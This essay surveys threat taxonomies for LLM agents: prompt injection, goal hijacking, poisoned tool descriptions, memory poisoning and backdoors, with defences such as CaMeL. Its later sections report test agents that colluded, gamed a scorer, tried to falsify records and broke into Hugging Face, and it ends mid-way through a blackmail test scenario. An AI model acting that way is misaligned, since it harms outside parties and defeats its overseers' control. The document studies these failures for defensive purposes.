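Goal hijacking generally means redirecting an agent's goal so that its later steps serve someone else's. Microsoft's definition also requires that the planted instructions appear to fit the legitimate task, and that they redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent. Suppose the supplier writes that it needs a list of the company's other orders before it can discuss delivery dates. The assistant might spend the rest of the run compiling that list, and every step would look like part of answering the email. A hidden instruction to "attach the price list" is different, because the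 assistant could obey it and still answer the question about dates. Bryan and colleagues called this outcome "agent action abuse", in which the agent keeps its original intent and also takes on the attacker's.

In session context contamination, an attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's reasoning in later steps without triggering a safety control at any single step. In the notation of the agent loop, the data arrives in an observation oᵢ and influences a later action aⱼ, where j ≥ i. The data is in the session history, not the stored memory Mₜ, so it disappears when the session ends unless the agent saves it. Memory poisoning, by contrast, carries over to later sessions. OWASP's ASI06 covers both.

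In inter-agent trust escalation, a compromised agent claims a false identity, or permissions it doesn't have, to an orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks. The compromised agent gains privileges because the orchestrator doesn't check the claim independently. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. The trick works through ordinary language instead of the system calls used in traditional software.

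Three of the other additions cover ways that hostile text reaches an agent: tampered plugins and prompt templates, the protocols that connect agents to tools, and images or screen text that a person would overlook. The last, capability disclosure, occurs when an agent reveals how it works, including the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks permission. Such a leak is mostly embarrassing in a chatbot, but in an agent it lets an attacker plan with much less trial and error. For the same reason, attackers used to copy classifiers before trying to evade them.

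Bypassing human approval was the failure that Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently, "at very high frequency". They tired reviewers with repeated requests, targeted systems that ask for approval only some of the time, and reached harmful results through a series of steps that did not seem to need review individually. In several tests, an outside input set off the whole attack, and no person acted after starting the agent.

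Microsoft describes these frequencies only in words, "very high" for approval bypass and "high" for injection and memory poisoning. It doesn't report rates, how many systems the team tested or how many attempts failed. Testers also tend to repeat what has worked before. The order is still some evidence against the view that the novel failures matter most, because version 1 had listed all three as existing failures. It is weaker evidence against the claim that agents need categories that classifiers did not, since approval bypass can't happen in a spam filter, which doesn't ask for approval.

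### Poisoned tool descriptions

Supply chain attacks provide some of the clearest experimental evidence for a separate category. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Each tool comes with a description in plain language, which the agent reads to decide when and how to use it. In May 2026, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, tested what happens when an attacker alters only the description:

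D_poisoned(T) = D_benign(T) ⊕ P

Here T is the tool, P is the malicious instruction and ⊕ means that the attacker embeds P in the original text. The attack succeeds if the agent makes P part of its plan and carries it out.

Liu and colleagues wrote 32 test cases in six risk categories, such as running unauthorised commands, leaking sensitive information and tampering with files. In each case they gave an agent a harmless request, such as summarising a document, in an isolated environment that contained both legitimate and poisoned tools. Scripts then collected changed files and logs, and people checked whether the hidden instruction had taken effect. They ran every case five times on each of eight models, for 160 runs per model.

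The average attack success rate across the six categories ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o, with a mean of about 88% for the eight models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better or worse. The agents also completed between 91.8% and 99.8% of the users' own requests, so most users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Liu and colleagues also compared tools that were new to the agent with familiar tools that an attacker had subverted. The attack succeeded 82.8% of the time with new tools and 95.2% with familiar ones. They attribute the gap to a bias towards tools the agent already trusts. But they also worded the attacks differently, presenting the hidden instruction as a requirement in the new tools and disguising it as routine maintenance in the familiar ones. The wording may account for some of the gap.

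A filter meant to block malicious prompts reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o only to 84.4%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 98.0% to 99.8%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that such filters can be counterproductive. But in 160 runs, that rise is about three more successful attacks, too few to support the conclusion.

The formula for planted content covers this attack, with the tool description as d, but it doesn't help a defender decide where to put the protection. The agent may read the poisoned description before it opens any email, so a filter on incoming mail would miss it. Microsoft advises companies to lock the version of each tool description and to treat the text as code. Neither measure would stop a hostile email, because there is no approved version to compare it with.

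### Old attacks that a new threat model can miss

New categories may lead security teams to stop looking for the old attacks. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026. The attackers they consider plant hostile content, distribute tampered plugins or share a system with the victim. The researchers assume the language model's weights can be trusted, so they exclude weight poisoning and model extraction.

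This is a sensible boundary for someone who runs OpenClaw on a commercial model. The user can't inspect the weights, and plugins are a more immediate danger. Microsoft reports 336 malicious ones in OpenClaw's marketplace. But the boundary is an assumption, not evidence that the old attacks no longer matter. Eight months later, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, whose hidden behaviour an attacker can later trigger. Frontier agents were able to detect the edits. Anyone who downloads model weights from a stranger still needs the poisoning category.

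### One event under several names

Suppose a hidden paragraph in the supplier's email makes the assistant abandon its task, collect the company's prices and send them to the supplier. A security team could correctly record this as a prompt injection, a goal hijack or a misuse of the email tool. Prompt injection describes the cause, goal hijack the resulting change in the agent's goal, and tool misuse the effect of that change.

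The published definitions contribute to this overlap. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* gives prompt injection as the primary attack vector for ASI01. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns the same entry into an audit rule with three conditions: the agent's goal departs from the original request, the departure traces back to an untrusted source, and later actions follow from it. Confirming a goal hijack by this rule therefore requires finding both a cause and an effect. Sotiropoulos's examples of tool misuse, supply chain attacks, code execution and memory poisoning also all begin with content an attacker crafted for an agent to process.

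Still, the labels mean different things. If the assistant obeys a hidden line about the price list and then finishes the employee's task, there has been an injection but no goal hijack. If it deletes the wrong files because her request was ambiguous, it has misused a tool without any attacker. The overlap is a problem mainly when someone wants to count incidents by category. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gave OWASP codes to 451 public records of incidents and demonstrations, allowing several codes for each. They decline to use the totals to estimate how common or dangerous each kind of failure is, partly because "the categories overlap".

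Microsoft's taxonomy has a similar problem. A poisoned tool description fits two of the seven new failure modes, supply chain compromise and plugin abuse. Version 1 listed effects separately from failure modes and classed the deliberate manipulation of an agent's intent as an effect, under "agent misalignment". Version 2 made goal hijacking a failure mode because, Microsoft explained, the first version had not sufficiently distinguished how an attacker compromises an agent from the aim of redirecting its goal. That is a good reason to record the method and the aim separately, but version 2 puts both in the same list.

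Defenders of these lists can reply that the lists are meant to help people protect agents, so their categories can overlap. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the OWASP entries as possible links in a chain that runs from goal hijack to tool misuse, cascading failures and human over-trust. Naming each link is useful because a security team can break the chain at any of them. The article also describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires.

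*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) supports this reply with a hypothetical case in which a coding agent reads hidden instructions in a comment and sends a developer's cloud credentials to an attacker. The paper describes the label "indirect prompt injection" as "correct but incomplete", because three other failures contributed. The agent had inherited the developer's permissions, nobody had checked where the tool server came from, and nobody could tell from the logs that the agent's access to the credentials was connected to the outgoing request. A better injection filter would not fix any of these failures.

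The reply works only if different labels lead to different protections, and so far they do so only partly. For its coding agent, *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* matches goal hijack with content filtering and scanning of "skills", which are packaged instructions an agent can load. It matches tool misuse with limits on which tools the agent can choose and isolation from the operating system. Supply chain attacks are listed separately, but every control for them already appears under one of the other two threats.

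A taxonomy can keep the new names and still count each event once if it records causes, aims and effects in separate fields. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists attackers' goals separately from their methods because an attacker can reach the same goal in several ways. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources, identified 284 distinct attacks and put each one in exactly one of eight classes, according to its decisive causal mechanism. They record the attacker's objective, the capability abused and the impact in separate fields, and they don't count an attack as new only because its objective differs.

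Their prompt injection class covers text that crosses the boundary between data and instructions. A separate class, for manipulation of goals, tasks and planning, covers attacks on how an agent selects its goals or tracks its task. It excludes ordinary cases in which an agent follows planted instructions. The theft of the price list therefore counts once, as a prompt injection, with data theft as the objective and email as the abused capability.

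This is the best repair so far, but it makes goal hijacking a much smaller category than OWASP's. OWASP's main mechanism for ASI01 is hidden text that an agent mistakes for its instructions, which counts as prompt injection under the new rules. Coders also have to judge which mechanism was decisive. The supplier who asks for a list of other orders both disguises an instruction as ordinary correspondence and manipulates the assistant's plan, so two careful coders might disagree. Truong-Le and colleagues also exclude ordinary model errors, so they have no class for a cascade that begins with an honest mistake or for a rogue agent that nobody attacked.

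## The view that threats should be sorted by system component, timing and authority

A company that has correctly labelled the theft of its price list as a prompt injection still has to decide where to put a defence. It could filter incoming email, limit which files the assistant can open, inspect what the assistant saves to memory or restrict whom it can write to. Any of these might have stopped the theft, and the company can't tell from the label which to choose.

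Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, criticizes most existing taxonomies for grouping together threats that developers must address in different parts of a system. The label "adversarial inputs", for example, covers both a computed perturbation that exploits the model's weights and a false document planted in an agent's memory. Developers have to address the perturbation in the model and the document in the software that manages memory.

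Critics of the threat categories built for classifiers disagree about what should replace them. Some researchers, including Chu, are mapping the components of an agent and classifying threats by where they occur. Others think computer security has had suitable categories for decades, based on who has the authority to do what. In their view, the security problems of agents arise mostly because designers ignore those categories.

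### Seven layers and four timing classes

Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model divides an agent system into seven layers. Each layer trusts something by default, and attackers abuse that trust.

| Layer | What it trusts | Example of a threat | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The trained weights | Backdoors, jailbreaks | Adversarial training |
| 2. Cognitive | Its own reasoning | Hijacked plans | Checking plans before execution |
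| 3. Memory | Whatever it retrieves | Memory poisoning | Recording where each entry came from |
| 4. Tool execution | Tool results | Indirect prompt injection | Isolation, limited permissions |
| 5. Coordination | Other agents' messages | Collusion | Signed messages |
| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools and models | Poisoned tool descriptions | Signed code |
| 7. Governance | The logs | Harm that nobody can trace | Monitoring over many sessions |

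The foundation and cognitive layers run on the same neural network. Chu separates them because an attacker can either exploit what training put into the weights or plant a false premise in the model's reasoning during a particular run.

The model's other axis is the delay between planting an attack and the harm it causes:

- T1: the harm follows within the same call to the model.
- T2: it follows later in the same session.
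- T3: it follows in a later session, by way of the agent's memory.
- T4: sessions don't limit the delay. Either an attacker has hidden something in the weights that waits for a trigger, or nobody has planted anything and the agent's behaviour drifts.

If the supplier's email makes the assistant's next action harmful, the attack is T1. If the assistant first has to find the price list and sends it a few steps later, the attack is T2. If the email gets the assistant to save a note on Monday that this supplier always receives current prices, and the assistant acts on that note on Thursday, the attack is T3. T3 is hard to spot because the logs show only an ordinary note on Monday and an ordinary email on Thursday, so someone has to compare the two sessions.

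The timing classes are most useful for working out how far back a defender's records need to go. They also expose a gap in testing, since Chu looked at ten benchmarks for agent security and found none that tests T3 or T4.

Chu calls the timing axis "orthogonal" to the layers, meaning that an attack's timing is independent of its location. Chu's coding rules don't quite allow this, because an attack counts as T3 only if it writes to memory, and a dormant attack counts as T4 only if it sits in the weights or the training data. An instruction that waits for months in a shared file, which MITRE would call a triggered prompt injection, meets neither condition, so it has no obvious timing class despite its long delay.

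### What the count of papers supports

Chu sorted 116 papers from 2021 to 2026 into the 28 cells of this grid, making 144 assignments because some papers belong in more than one cell. Only nine assignments (6.3%) combine one of the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) with one of the two slowest timing classes. Chu regards the threats in these cells as the most serious and concludes that the more serious a threat is, the less research it gets.

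The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Of the 144 assignments, 38 are in the top three layers and 39 are in T3 or T4. If a paper's layer had nothing to do with its timing class, the zone would contain about

38 × 39 / 144 ≈ 10

assignments, and it contains nine. Researchers have paid less attention to the upper layers, and less to slow attacks, but the combination is no more neglected than those two facts would predict.

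The claim about severity is less well supported. Chu gives rules for assigning a paper to a layer and a timing class but none for scoring a threat's severity. One reason Chu gives for the claim is that these threats take longest to detect, but that follows from how the timing classes are defined. A slow attack on a calendar could still do less damage than a fast one on a bank account.

Chu also did all the coding alone, and one worked example shows why a second coder would help. The example is a study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. Chu assigns it to both T3 and T4, but the rules reserve T3 for attacks that write to memory, and the hidden behaviour is in the weights. Chu also places the study in the governance layer, despite describing its implications for governance as discussion rather than a contribution. A coder who followed the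 written rules would leave it out of that layer, reducing the nine assignments to eight.

Errors of this size don't change the overall result. When Chu dropped papers or shuffled assignments at random, the zone's share stayed between about 5% and 8%. A bigger worry is that the search mostly excluded vendors' advisories, red-team reports and talks at hacker conferences, where much of the practical work on compromised tools and packages appears.

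### A proof that depends on separate layers

The layered model would be most valuable if it could prove that certain defences are useless against certain attacks. Chu offers such a proof. Let Rᵢ be the kind of information in which attacks on layer i take place, such as weights for the foundation layer or stored entries for memory, and assume that no two layers share any:

Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j

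Now take a defence d that reads only Rᵢ and an attack a that changes only Rⱼ. The defence receives the same inputs whether or not the attack is under way, so

Pr[d raises an alert | a] = Pr[d raises an alert | no attack]

Chu concludes that every layer needs its own defence, because a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack at another.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that the defence reads only one kind of information and the attack touches only another. Its relevance depends on whether real attacks on agents stay inside one layer, and text rarely does. The supplier's hidden sentence is a tool result when the assistant opens the email, part of the model's reasoning when it plans the reply, and a memory entry if it saves a note. A filter that reads text might catch the sentence at any of these points.

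Attacks also tend to cause harm in a different layer from the one where they began. A poisoned note does no damage to the company until the assistant acts on it, for example by sending an email, and that email is visible at the tool layer. A rule there against emailing unfamiliar addresses could stop the attack even if nobody had noticed the note.

Chu's theorem excludes attacks that span several layers and defences that read more than one kind of information. But Chu warns in the same survey that dangerous attacks often cross layers, and describes the attack surfaces of memory and tools as "not orthogonal". The theorem therefore leaves out many of the attacks that Chu worries about most. Chu's argument still supports the more modest point that a check on the user's messages won't catch a hostile document that the agent retrieves ten steps later. Chu also re-sorts five documented attacks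 by layer to show that the placement of defences changes, which is better evidence than the proof.

### Boundaries, mechanisms and stages

It is possible to sort by component without assuming separate components. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, describe each threat with four sets of labels:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the part of the system affected, such as the agent's goal or its memory. B is the boundary the attack crosses, such as the one between an agent and a tool or between two agents. P is the security property violated. A lists the kinds of system in which researchers have tried the attack, from single agents to several multi-agent arrangements. Each set can hold more than one label, so a poisoned note that leads to a harmful email can fall under both memory and tools.

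Separating B from S is the main improvement for someone placing defences. The damage may be in the assistant's memory even though the attack entered at the boundary between the assistant and its mailbox, and a company can protect either. Baek and colleagues also add properties that the classic three of confidentiality, integrity and availability don't distinguish, including "goal integrity" and, for agents that control machines, physical safety.

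The tradeoff is that the labels don't record timing, including the order in which an attack crosses boundaries. A single attack also needn't involve every label given to its family of threats. An analyst couldn't reconstruct Monday's note and Thursday's email from the labels.

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had published code, prompts or data. Most of the 22 tested attacks on reasoning, memory or tools in single agents, while fewer examined long-running threats or complex groups of agents. This agrees in direction with Chu's count, but Baek and colleagues interpret their result more cautiously, saying it describes the studies they selected and doesn't establish gaps in the whole field.

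*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) looks beneath the components for causes and traces 17 families of threats to six mechanisms. Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking share the same main mechanism, "instruction boundary collapse", in which an agent fails to separate orders from data. Adversarial examples, the altered inputs studied in classic evasion research, have a different main mechanism. If this is right, it counts against treating prompt injection as evasion in text form, because work on one mechanism may do little about the other.

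Kill-chain models restore the order of events. Security teams borrowed the term from military planners, who used it for the stages of an attack. In early 2026 the security researchers Bruce Schneier, Ben Nassi and colleagues proposed a "promptware kill chain" for attacks on language-model applications. It runs from initial access through privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement to the attacker's final objective. In an elaborate version of the price-list theft, the email gains access, its wording gets past the model's safety training, and the assistant searches the files for anything valuable. The assistant then saves a note so the attack survives the session, fetches new instructions from a web page, passes them to the second agent and finally sends the list.

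Reconnaissance comes unusually late in this chain. In older intrusions, attackers usually studied the target before breaking in, whereas this attacker can get in first and have the assistant look around. A list of components would not reveal that difference. But the simple theft needs only the first and last links, so a company that relied on breaking the chain in the middle would miss it. Chu also draws chains, which run across layers. In one, hostile content arrives through a tool, is stored in memory and ends as a failure of governance because no log connects the two sessions.

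### The confused deputy

Chu's analysis of the tool layer leads back to much older ideas about authority. An agent should give the most weight to its developer, then to the company that runs it, then to its user, and the least to whatever it finds in its environment. Chu calls the failure to keep this order "principal trust inversion" and traces every attack in the tool layer to it. This diagnosis fits prompt injection well, but it doesn't cover the whole layer, which also includes agents that break into other people's systems at their user's request.

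The standard case of misused authority comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company ran a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to that file because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

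Nobody broke a rule that the operating system could check. The user had no permission to use the billing file, but the compiler did, and it was acting as the user's deputy. Hardy's remedy was a "capability", a single reference that names a file and gives permission to use it. To make the compiler use the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user would not have had.

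The supplier is in much the same position as Hardy's user. It can't open the price list but the assistant can, so the supplier gets the assistant to do it. On this analysis, the defence belongs at the point where the assistant uses the employee's authority, however the request arrived.

The analogy is limited because Hardy's user controlled only a file name, and the compiler's code stayed the same. An email can change what the assistant decides to do next, which is more like letting the user rewrite part of the compiler. Capabilities will help only if something other than the model decides which permissions each instruction gets.

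Least privilege is the related rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Companies that deploy agents often ignore it. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, told NIST that it was seeing agents with "far too much access with insufficient containment".

Tighter permissions would help with careless deployments, but they don't solve the supplier's case. To answer a question about delivery dates, the assistant may need to read an order file that also contains prices, and it has to email the supplier. Chu describes the general problem as a sequence of actions that are each authorised, although their combined effect is not.

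Information-flow control deals with such combinations by attaching labels to data. Let readers(x) be the set of people allowed to see an item x. If the assistant produces a new item d from x₁ to xₘ, then

readers(d) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₘ)

and software outside the model lets d go only to someone in that set. The supplier may see the delivery schedule but not the price list. A reply that draws on the schedule can therefore go out, while one that draws on both can't. The rule doesn't need to know whether an attacker, a bad plan or a careless request led to the reply.

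### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Labelling every piece of data is a lot of work, so practitioners have looked for simpler tests. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent that has all three, as the office assistant does when it reads email, can read an attacker's instructions, collect something secret and send it away. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails.

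The trifecta is about stolen data. An agent that reads hostile text and can delete files may do serious damage without sending anything anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published that October, widened the last condition to cover this. Give an agent one point for processing untrusted input, one for access to sensitive systems or private data, and one for the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule is then

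untrusted input + sensitive access + external effect ≤ 2

within a session. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, which could mean a person who approves its actions.

A developer can apply this rule of thumb before anyone has thought of a specific attack, which is a considerable advantage over a list of ten threats. However, two points do not guarantee safety, because, as Willison pointed out, untrusted input combined with the power to change things can be harmful by itself. The fallback, human approval, is also weak in practice, since Microsoft's testers often got past it.

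The rule can also fail when untrusted content carries over from one session to a later one. Suppose Monday's session reads outside email but has no access to the price list, and Thursday's session can see the price list and send messages but reads no outside email. Each session scores two. But if the note saved on Monday came from the supplier's email, Thursday's session is processing untrusted input that its score doesn't include. The rule holds up only if the note keeps a label that records its origin. Handling this case takes both the timing classes and the older categories, because T3 identifies a problem that a rule about single sessions can miss, and tracking information flow fixes it.

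### Separating control from data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built these ideas into a working agent in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models and an ordinary program that enforces the rules.

The "privileged" model receives the employee's request but none of the content the agent retrieves. It turns the request into a short program that finds the supplier's latest email, extracts the order number, looks up the delivery date, writes a reply and sends it to the supplier. The "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the order number, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program line by line, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

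A hidden request for the price list cannot add a line to the program, but it could still make the quarantined model return a false value, such as the wrong address. CaMeL therefore needs the labels as well as the two models. If the address came from untrusted text, a policy can stop the email or require the employee's approval.

On AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee, though CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the chunks of text by which providers charge.

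The guarantee is only as good as the policies people write for it. It doesn't cover hostile text that merely makes a summary misleading, since no forbidden action takes place. The design also works best when the privileged model can write the plan in advance. If an employee asks the assistant to "do whatever the supplier needs", the plan depends on the untrusted email, and the agent must either refuse or give up some of the separation.

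CaMeL is the strongest argument for sorting threats by authority first. It controls which text can give instructions and where each piece of data can go. These controls make several entries on the newer threat lists less dangerous at once, without anyone having to decide whether an attack is a goal hijack or a misuse of tools.

### What respondents told NIST

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked how much of the security risk of AI agents is new. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in password checking, and concentrated on three kinds that come from machine learning: hostile data during training or use, deliberately placed backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective although nobody has tampered with them. Poisoning and backdoors therefore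 count as new here only by comparison with ordinary software, since people who studied classifiers already knew about them.

In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) published NIST's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. They report wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The agreement on novelty is weaker evidence than it looks, because NIST opened by asking for the "unique" threats to agents, "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", which left respondents who saw none with little to write.

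*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) is a Washington think tank's digest of more than 80 substantive comments, in which indirect prompt injection was the leading threat. Respondents said agents differ from both chatbots and ordinary software because they combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many steps taken at machine speed. Delegated authority had already caused the compiler problem described in 1988, and programs stored data before that. The novelty respondents described lay mostly in combining these features with a model that can mistake data for instructions.

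Supporters of this view treated part of the problem as ordinary computer security, and most often recommended least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs. Several wanted at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model, and some cited adaptive attacks that got past defences against injection and jailbreaking more than 90% of the time. Many also wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity and narrowly limited credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, wrote that current practices "frequently violate foundational security principles".

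Some of these respondents sell what they recommend, including Okta, which sells identity management and asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities". Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST adopts could give its inventor a lasting advantage. These commercial interests are a reason to discount any one vendor's proposal, but they hardly explain why model developers, banks, trade associations and academics converged on the same long-standing principles.

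Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one, but they also found places where the existing documents fail. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm through actions it has permission to take.

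## The view that the adversary itself is the wrong starting point

An agent can do serious harm with its own permissions without any attacker, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. The office assistant might send the company's price list to the supplier because the employee told it to "give them whatever they need", or because including prices seemed to make the answer more complete. Evasion, poisoning, inversion, membership inference and extraction are all attacks on a model, so none of them describes this leak.

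Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude "failures outside the context of adversarial use" from their taxonomy. Four of their five axes describe the attack or the attacker, so an analyst classifying a leak that had no attacker could fill in only the fifth, the type of system.

The formula for planted content makes the gap easier to see. An attacker chooses the content d to raise the probability that a run τ falls in B, the set of harmful trajectories. If nobody plants anything, the probability is

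p₀ = Pr[τ ∈ B | u, ∅]

where u is the user's request and ∅ means that d is empty. For a classifier, p₀ is the ordinary error rate, which engineers can measure separately from security. For an agent with a mailbox and a company's files, p₀ is the chance of a leak, a deletion or a break-in that nobody asked for. Research on attacks measures how far an attacker can push the probability above p₀. The alternative is to start from B and treat an attacker as one possible cause. OWASP's entry on rogue agents goes part of the way, but it also covers agents that an attacker has compromised.

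### A definition of uninstructed action

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It makes the distinction more precise by defining an "SI control incident", using the government's new term for AI. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The definition does not require harm to any outsider.

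An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. An agent that obeys a prompt injection therefore counts as instructed, even though its operator never wanted the result. So does a model with a planted backdoor.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the incident, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. A single event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But a control incident can fall outside computer security, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery.

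The price list could leave the company in any of these ways:

| What happened | Kind of event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys a hidden line in the supplier's email | Attack | An adversary directed the action |
| A fault in the mail program attaches the wrong file | Accident | The assistant never chose to send the list |
| The employee asks for a folder to be sent, forgetting that the list is in it | Accident | The operator's side directed the action |
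| The assistant sends the list to get a faster answer, against company policy | Uninstructed action | The assistant chose to cross a limit, and nobody directed it to |

The definition doesn't require intent, so an investigator can apply it without deciding whether a model "wanted" anything. It is less helpful in borderline cases. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so "significant" has no threshold yet. Implicit policies are also easier to identify after something has gone wrong. If the employee says "give them whatever they need" and the company has no written rule about prices, one investigator could conclude that the model followed an instruction and another that it broke an implicit limit.

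### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face at first described the intrusion as an attack, saying in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily that it matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been taking a test.

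*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of their behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly with the help of AI agents. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could redact non-public information.

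The test was ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI's instructions prohibited any other route. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those that took part in the break-in ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. By one estimate, 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit through the specified flaw, which the test's designers had not intended.

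OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal server. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders there that other agents could see. It put a request for help in a folder's name. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way, and by 13 July about 1,200 had joined.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the imagined check. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others to falsify the records of their own actions. One agent handed out hundreds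 of assignments. Several gave up their own chance of passing to test a method for the others.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier test runs, with clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. The next day agents found ways into the company's servers, and most dropped their other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part, taking control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copying some private data. A large share of the runs stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

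At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion. They had AI agents tag the reasons given by 100 of the attacking agents, all of which had joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Of the 100, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of other runs, and 21 cited helping other agents. When the tagging agents had to pick one main motive for each, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

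These numbers are rough because the investigators did not check the tags in detail, and the tagging agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", although it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product.

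The agents understood their instructions. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. One agent asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner for access, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

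For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary intrusion with stolen credentials. The classifier taxonomies don't cover what happened on OpenAI's side. Barreno and colleagues separated attacks on a learning system from intrusions into the computers it guards, but in July the learning systems carried out the intrusion and nobody had attacked them. The definition of a control incident fits much better, but it is hard to apply where the agents took instructions from each other. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then read "GO" in another agent's message and treated it as permission. This was an instructed action, much like obeying a hostile email, if the other agent counts as an adversarial source, and an uninstructed one if it doesn't. The definition has no rule for messages from a fellow agent in the same test.

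It is also unclear how far the incident applies to ordinary workplaces, because these agents had been told to hack something, with safeguards off. In a later version of the test, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. The incident shows that p₀ can be well above zero for a very serious harm, but it is weak evidence about p₀ for an assistant that answers suppliers.

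### Blackmail in a fictional company

A year earlier, the AI company Anthropic had deliberately tested for uninstructed harm, using models that are now well out of date. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's email, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model's only real options were to accept replacement or to blackmail the engineer.

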